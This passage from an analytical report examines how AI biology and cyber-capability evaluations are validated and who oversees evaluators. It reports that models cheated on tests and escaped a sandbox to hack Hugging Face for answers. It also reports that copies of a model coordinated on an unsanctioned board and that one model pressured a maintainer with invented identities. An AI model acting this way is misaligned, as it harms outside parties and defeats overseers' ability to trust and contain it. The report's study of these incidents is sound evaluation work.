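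This changes the explanation for the poor results. If 56 people had chosen the right materials and 12 succeeded, the main obstacle would seem to be practical skill. But only 29 did, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did, and bad advice from AI looks like a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues admit they can't know how the others would have done with the right materials. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

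Biologists are less reliable at predicting what beginners will find difficult. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still expected nearly three times as many people in the internet group to finish the core tasks as did. They also expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it without one.

Biosecurity specialists have to judge what success at harmless tasks means for a real threat. Participants did the steps as separate, partly simplified tasks, and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. An attacker would have to do both and carry out the full process, but could take longer than eight weeks. Specialists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to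 misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience as a defence. Their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience is relevant, but Hong's results show that experienced people can misjudge beginners in either direction.

AI evaluators can judge whether participants got the most out of the models. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat novices using them. Both findings suggest a more skilled user would have got more help. But people in Hong's trial who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so using it more may not be enough by itself.

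Some of the people best placed to check this trial had helped with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with design or operations. The funders had no authority over the design. SecureBio and RAND staff also helped, and researchers from both organisations later found the problem with the cloning data. Their earlier involvement evidently didn't stop them from criticising the trial, which they could do because they had access to the transcripts and notebooks.

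### A harmful outcome that nobody can test

The CAST researchers could count deaths, but an uplift trial can't ethically let participants make biological weapons to see how many succeed. Even making weapon components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Bio hazards*.

Researchers could still test part of the inference by giving the same people and models both written tests and harmless laboratory tasks, then checking whether larger gains on the tests go with larger gains on the tasks. Medical statisticians check substitute endpoints similarly, by comparing effects on the endpoint with effects on patients across many trials. AI evaluators have too few laboratory trials to make this comparison yet.

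The rest of the inference, from harmless laboratory work to a weapon, depends on judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports such judgements from biology experts and people with good forecasting records. Before the results came out, these forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Their estimates of the risk of an attack may be the best available, but nobody can check those against a result, so they should have wide margins of error.

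### Models that change faster than trials

Medical checklists for planning and reporting trials generally assume the treatment stays the same. *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews in which 16 people who had run uplift trials described the difficulty of studying models and users that both keep changing. It recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 with about two weeks left. This was more realistic, but it means their results don't describe any single model.

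A long trial produces results about old models. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. METR thinks future trials could be faster without losing rigour, and suggests that AI companies could pool the cost.

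Researchers can update an old trial cheaply by giving its recorded questions to a newer model and asking biologists to grade the answers. This shows whether the advice has improved. But a participant who got better advice would then have asked different questions, so researchers can't use the old transcripts to estimate how many more people would have finished.

Negative results also become outdated faster than positive ones. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, it would be reasonable to assume that more capable models would help at least as much, unless their developers had added safeguards. A finding that the 2025 models gave little help is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Slow trials are therefore better suited to confirming a danger than to ruling one out, but companies that want to release a new model mostly need evidence that rules danger out.

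## Who can validate AI evaluations borrowed from security testing?

Evaluators of AI hacking can observe something much closer to the harm they worry about than evaluators of biological risk can. A company can hire people to break into its own network, and if they get in, it knows that a break-in is possible. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as a virology exam or a harmless laboratory task.

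Security testers have several ways of working:

- In a *penetration test*, a company hires testers to look for weaknesses in named systems within a fixed period and report what they find.
- In *red teaming*, testers imitate a particular kind of attacker and pursue a goal, such as reaching the payroll records. Most staff don't know about the exercise, so it also shows whether the defenders notice.
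- In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, players exploit planted weaknesses to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". It shows how skilled the players are.
- In a *bug bounty* programme, a company pays outsiders who report genuine flaws under published rules.

AI companies also use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, for example by persuading it to ignore its safeguards. The model is the target in those attempts, but it is the attacker in a dangerous-capability evaluation for hacking. The evaluation therefore measures the model's skill rather than the security of a network, which is what a penetration test measures. Of the borrowed methods, only capture-the-flag exercises were originally meant to measure an attacker's skill, so a penetration tester's experience of judging networks doesn't automatically extend to judging models.

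### What finding nothing shows

A tester who breaks into a system proves that a flaw exists, which anyone can check by repeating the steps, but finding no flaw proves much less. If each tester has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, five testers working independently will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7^5). If all five rely on the same scanning software, they may do hardly better than one. A report of no flaws therefore means little unless the testers also state how long they looked, where, and with what tools.

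A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

The result also depends on how much computing the evaluators allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) normally limits models to 2.5 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text a model processes, on each of its smaller hacking tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI reasonably keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release would want the result without it.

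### How the profession vouches for testers

Companies that hire penetration testers can rarely judge the work themselves, so they rely on accreditation. CREST, a non-profit membership body, assesses testing companies' procedures and sets practical exams for individual testers. Under the UK's CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government systems and other essential services, and requires qualified people to lead the work.

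Financial regulators ask more of important banks. In the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, one firm studies which attackers are likely to target a bank and how they operate. Testers then imitate those attackers' methods on the bank's live systems, and regulators follow the process. The European Union has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, whose tests deliberately have no pass or fail.

These schemes give a bank good reason to think its testers are competent and won't damage its systems, but they don't measure what share of its flaws the testers found. Passing an exam with planted flaws shows that a candidate could find those, but a real network has an unknown number of others. The profession has no routine equivalent of the studies that measure error rates in forensic science. An accredited tester could therefore vouch for how someone ran an AI evaluation without being able to say how accurate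 the result is.

### From capture-the-flag to cyber ranges

AISI began with public capture-the-flag tasks and then commissioned its own *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with several computers and a long route to the goal. It did so because the public tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real attackers face, according to a summary of Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

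AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how much results can differ between capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

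When a model stalls partway through a cyber range, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the record of completed steps can't show which. It also treats comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on smaller tasks, even though ranges are more realistic, because AISI has few ranges and many tasks.

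AI companies run their own cyber ranges and use outside ones. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the testing firm Irregular, Anthropic reported scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

None of the early AISI ranges had defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", in all 12 attempts. The security company SpecterOps helped build that range and the NCSC helped review its defences, so people from the security field checked the part they know best. SpecterOps also sells ranges for AI testing and quotes AISI's thanks on its sales page, so it has some interest in the ranges' reputation.

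The builders of Zero Energy did not deliberately include a way in, so if every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were weak or the task was impossible. Two models succeeded, which shows that the task was possible even though the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and its length at 15.4 hours. It also lists AISI's caveats. The range had automatic protection software but nobody responding to alerts, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. An error in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Penetration testers often start inside a network on purpose, to find out what an intruder could do next, so the test is still useful as a measure of what the models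 can do once inside, rather than of whether they can break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions, outside and inside the network, in the next version.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh's knowledge of real networks matters here, since neither a statistician nor an AI engineer could say how Zero Energy compares with an ordinary company.

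### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker needs both skills. For example, an attacker might first notice that a line of code could corrupt a computer's memory, then work out how to use this to take control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

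Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploiting security flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some early comparisons had suggested that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

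Working out a benchmark's maximum achievable score takes security knowledge. ExploitGym presents a benchmark of 898 real flaws and estimates that an attacker could take full control through only 60 to 70% of them. Epoch therefore treated 65%, about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploited 292 would get 33% on the raw count and 50% after this correction. Someone who saw only the results table could not tell that the correction was necessary.

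Epoch had no benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise doesn't prove that models had suddenly become much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million of model use to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching, and a medical researcher would notice at once that there was no control group to test this.

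The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if curl had few flaws left to find. A fairer comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code, containing known flaws.

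Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. It probably helped more by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A company that reports a single "cyber" score would hide the difference between finding and exploiting flaws, which matters to defenders because they mainly need to find flaws before attackers do.

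### When the model leaves the test

Before penetration testers start, they agree with the client on a *scope*, which lists the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and the people to call if something goes wrong. AI evaluators also set limits, but models sometimes break them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule to reach the goal. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since AISI's automatic monitor can miss cases.

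A human tester who goes out of scope breaks a contract but may still find a real flaw, whereas a model that looks up the answer gets credit for a skill it didn't use. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing capability results to make sure cheating hasn't raised the scores. Asking the model is a poor substitute for reading them, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

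In July 2026, models in two separate tests targeted real organisations. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but according to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

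*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 copies of the models used an unsanctioned message board. The copies found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

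The scores from those runs can't be trusted as a measure of the intended skill. But the break-in is stronger evidence of hacking ability than any simulated network could provide, because the target was a real company with its own defenders. OpenAI drew the same conclusion about its models' real-world abilities. Such tests usually lack outside evidence of this kind, and this one produced it by accident.

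The second incident happened while AISI was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

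AISI had given these models internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so they had not escaped as OpenAI's models had. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope.

### Whose rules should govern a test?

Penetration testers need permission from the system's owner, and may be committing a crime without it. So OpenAI and AISI could authorise attacks on their own simulated networks, but not on Hugging Face or a stranger's software project. Testers also normally ask beforehand whether they may try to deceive people. AISI hadn't specifically told the models not to deceive anyone because, it said, such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

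In principle, the security profession's rules would have filled that gap, but they assume a tester who understands the limits and has a reason to respect them. A human tester who ignores the limits could lose a licence, a job or their freedom, whereas a model faces none of these penalties and may not recognise where the exercise ends. After investigating incidents with its own models, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. AISI now says that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

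AI evaluators reasonably object that strict containment may hide what a model can do. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and two models still succeeded, so the restriction didn't hide that they could. If they had failed, someone could reasonably have asked whether they would have succeeded with online tools and information. The objection therefore matters most when a company wants to show that a model is *not* dangerous.

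The people who design an evaluation are probably the best judges of that loss, but they are poorly placed to decide alone whether the test is worth the risk, because they benefit from a more informative result while strangers bear much of the harm if the test goes wrong. It would make more sense for them to propose the conditions and for someone with no stake in the score to approve them.

Security expertise alone may not be enough for that role. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, Irregular, a specialist in testing AI, was evaluating the models in several of the year's other incidents. The approver would also need to know how current models behave, because experience with older models can mislead. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

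Rules about monitoring are easier to agree on. After the incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting problems afterwards wouldn't be enough. AISI's security team had noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring, not a system that watched the evaluation. It is now building one that can block actions as they happen. Internet access will also need a specific justification.

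The British government is considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans place no obligation on AI developers, and that any reporting duty might fall only on the organisations attacked.

### Scope and reporting in AI red teaming

Critics complained about missing norms well before these incidents. Freedom to Tinker describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testers have standard rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that his process for flaws in AI models was little more than writing a paper and putting it online. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of companies build on, it isn't clear whether the finder should tell only the developer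 or those companies too. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI added that there was no clear framework showing which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and on which subjects.

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, had argued in the workshop's opening keynote that the comparison has limits, because AI systems behave probabilistically and it is hard to determine what harm they cause or how. A programmer can usually reproduce a software flaw, fix it and check the fix, but a model may give a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. This is a good reason not to adopt security's rules unchanged, though it applies less to hacking evaluations, where the model either reaches the goal or doesn't. Chowdhury still wanted independent oversight and legal protection for outside testers.

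Others have started to write the missing norms. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a disclosure process for AI flaws modelled on the one for software. AISI and the NCSC explored a similar adaptation in September 2025. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers the threats companies should plan for and where they agree on thresholds. Companies know their models well, but their agreement about what counts as dangerous needs outside review for the same reason that a voiceprint promoter's testimony did.

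Even the basic scores still lack a common format. Epoch's appendix shows that AISI reports a model's average success rate on a single attempt at each capture-the-flag task, while OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt would score 10% by AISI's method and 72% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.9^12). Both methods are reasonable, because the 72% figure matters if an attacker can retry unnoticed and the 10% figure matters if the attacker gets only one chance. But if two equally capable models were scored by different methods, someone who compared the scores without reading the methods would conclude that one model was seven times as good as the other.

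## Who decides today whether an AI evaluation is good enough?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their evaluations are good enough. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no law requires them to use outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. Outsiders can still run their own tests, see the results of a company's tests, or examine whether the company chose a suitable test and drew the right conclusion from it. Only the last of these validates the company's method, so it matters which ones an agreement allows.

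### What companies let outsiders judge

Under safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the scores. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which independent teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams tested abilities including planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. Their results supplement OpenAI's own evaluations under the framework. Controlling their own tests doesn't give the teams a say over whether OpenAI's tests were adequate.

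Anthropic has gone further by letting METR review the arguments in its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

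METR judged that the report didn't support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. The FDA's reviewers did similar work on the kidney biomarkers, but they advised an agency that could refuse approval. METR could recommend a better survey and publish its objections. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review probably had some effect.

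A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a more serious disagreement. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

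METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought this meant the models had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy. Many people would call the top of that range dramatic, but few would say so of the bottom. A statistician might be able to narrow the range but couldn't say how large a speed-up must be to count as dramatic. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether a model has met it.

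### Evaluators inside the companies

After the July incidents, AI companies promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside them with access similar to an employee's. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA also signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic added METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's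 own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
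3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity specialist and the evaluator closest to the source field, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, the most restrictive, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish criticism of the chapter. METR, which mainly studies AI systems, is in the third tier and can publish its findings without permission. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

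Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need skill in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. A virologist or statistician who had never worked with AI wouldn't fit this description, even though either might find a fault that an AI specialist would miss. For example, noticing that many novices in the Active Site trial had used the wrong cloning materials required laboratory knowledge.

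On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training a model by rewarding good results.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
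| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce has the clearest mandate to judge a method. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will see the tests, transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. But these are alignment evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it is able to do. As OpenAI describes the agreements,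 none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI's biology or hacking tests are valid.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so people who oversee the company can compare the evidence with the conclusions even if the public can't.

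Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues reran a test until a model passed. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of the earlier runs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

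OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

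Von Arx's objection matters most for checking whether staff ran a test properly. A statistician can use the results and a description of the method to judge whether the sample was large enough. But an evaluator often has to ask the people who were there, or read their messages from the time, to learn that someone changed the instructions halfway through.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the team members and gives each assessor different terms. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself confirms that its staff need OpenAI's approval. The different terms seem less worrying, since different investigations need different evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but points out that none of the four will check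 whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### What evaluators want from companies

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, an industry group of evaluators published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control.
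2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee.

The forum's first condition rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess. NPR reports that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. If that business is significant, Accenture didn't meet the condition when it became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator.

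The second condition is the most relevant to borrowed tests. The signatories want each organisation to have deep technical expertise in its risk area, and evaluators to be able to say publicly where they disagree. That would let a biosecurity group contradict an AI evaluator about the same virology score. But the letter doesn't name any disciplines. Most of its notable signatories work on AI or AI policy, although they include staff from SecureBio and from Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

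The fourth condition protects evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods". The signatories don't say who decides what is reasonable. That could easily become the main point in a dispute, since a company that disliked a result would probably begin by calling the method unreasonable.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a more detailed standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR describes one such disclosure from SecureBio. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test an Astra model before release, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. It ended up with four days, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1. Four days may be enough to run an existing test on a new model, but it is much too short to find out whether the test still measures the right thing, which might require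 new questions, human comparisons or laboratory work.

Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, so the evaluators are partly setting the conditions for their own work. They would benefit from longer contracts and more secure funding. Still, AEF-1 makes it easier for readers to discount an evaluation done under poor conditions, and it also requires evaluators who follow it to disclose their own conflicts of interest.

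### Independence and funding

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. That should make it easier to publish something a company dislikes, but METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its access gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

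Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, though each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund, so an evaluator wouldn't lose a company's fees for giving it bad news, but someone would still have to choose the evaluator.

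Goodfire's position as an assessor is more awkward because its client, OpenAI, reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own, which suggests good motives. But Mowshowitz, who cites the report, thinks Goodfire's work resembles ordinary contract work for OpenAI.

Complete independence may be unrealistic in such a small field. NPR cites an estimate of only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and advised the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they evaluate. The Illinois court had the same problem with the eye test, because every witness had some stake. Experts from the source fields may have fewer ties to AI companies, but they tend to know less about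 the models.

One of the companies' proposals could make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that people negotiating the agreements have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but fewer evaluators would be able to compare two companies' biology tests and notice that one leaves out an important step.

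The same report describes a dispute over who controls the findings. People familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. Even when evaluators control their methods and conclusions, the company decides which evaluators get access, so it could avoid one whose methods it expects to dislike.

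### Can anyone else check the evaluators?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. This would reduce the need to trust evaluators, because outside scientists could judge them as well as the companies, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

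Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, but the argument applies just as well to biology and hacking tests. It also allows a role for experts from the source fields. A trial statistician who would never spend four months inside OpenAI could read a published method over a weekend and find a mistake.

METR published an appendix on how it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't share the code or the prompts it gave to AI systems. The prompts matter because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the instructions contributed to these errors.

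Redactions are a bigger obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the conclusions follow from it. This is a particular problem because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

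Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. This is believable, because a rival would want details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The defence in *Pickett* could examine TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, but independent scientists who doubt METR's reading of the evidence have no comparable procedure for seeing that evidence.

### Government guidance and proposed laws

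The UK AI Security Institute designs and runs its own tests, so it can change a method it finds inadequate, as it is doing with its hacking ranges. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both countries belong to a ten-member network that also includes the European Union. In July, the network published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's guidance.

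*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to decide on their purpose and define precisely what they want to measure before looking for an existing test that fits. They should inspect the test's questions by hand where possible, find out whether models have already reached the top scores, and check that it has enough questions to detect the differences they care about. If a computer grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

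An evaluator following these steps would, for example, ask biologists to grade a sample of answers to the DNA screening test before relying on its error-prone automatic scores. The guidance also distinguishes tests that directly measure an ability from tests that are only related to it, as the Virology Capabilities Test is to weapon-making. For the second kind, the network recommends using threat models and subject-matter expertise to support the connection.

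The network's guidance covers existing automated tests. It leaves out most of the harder cases, including uplift trials, red teaming, expert assessments of capability and tests of AI agents, though the network says many of the practices also apply to agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. For uplift trials, the network refers readers to suggestions from the research organisation RAND, and for agents to several sources, including METR's protocol. Evaluators who follow the guidance will therefore rely partly on other evaluators' methods, and nobody has to approve the justification they give.

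The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more demanding standard. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means that the test's design supports its result. In an uplift trial, for example, the AI group should have done better because of the AI, not because its members were more experienced. A trial statistician could check this, and a second team could check reproducibility. External validity is much harder to demonstrate for biological weapons because nobody can ethically test the real outcome.

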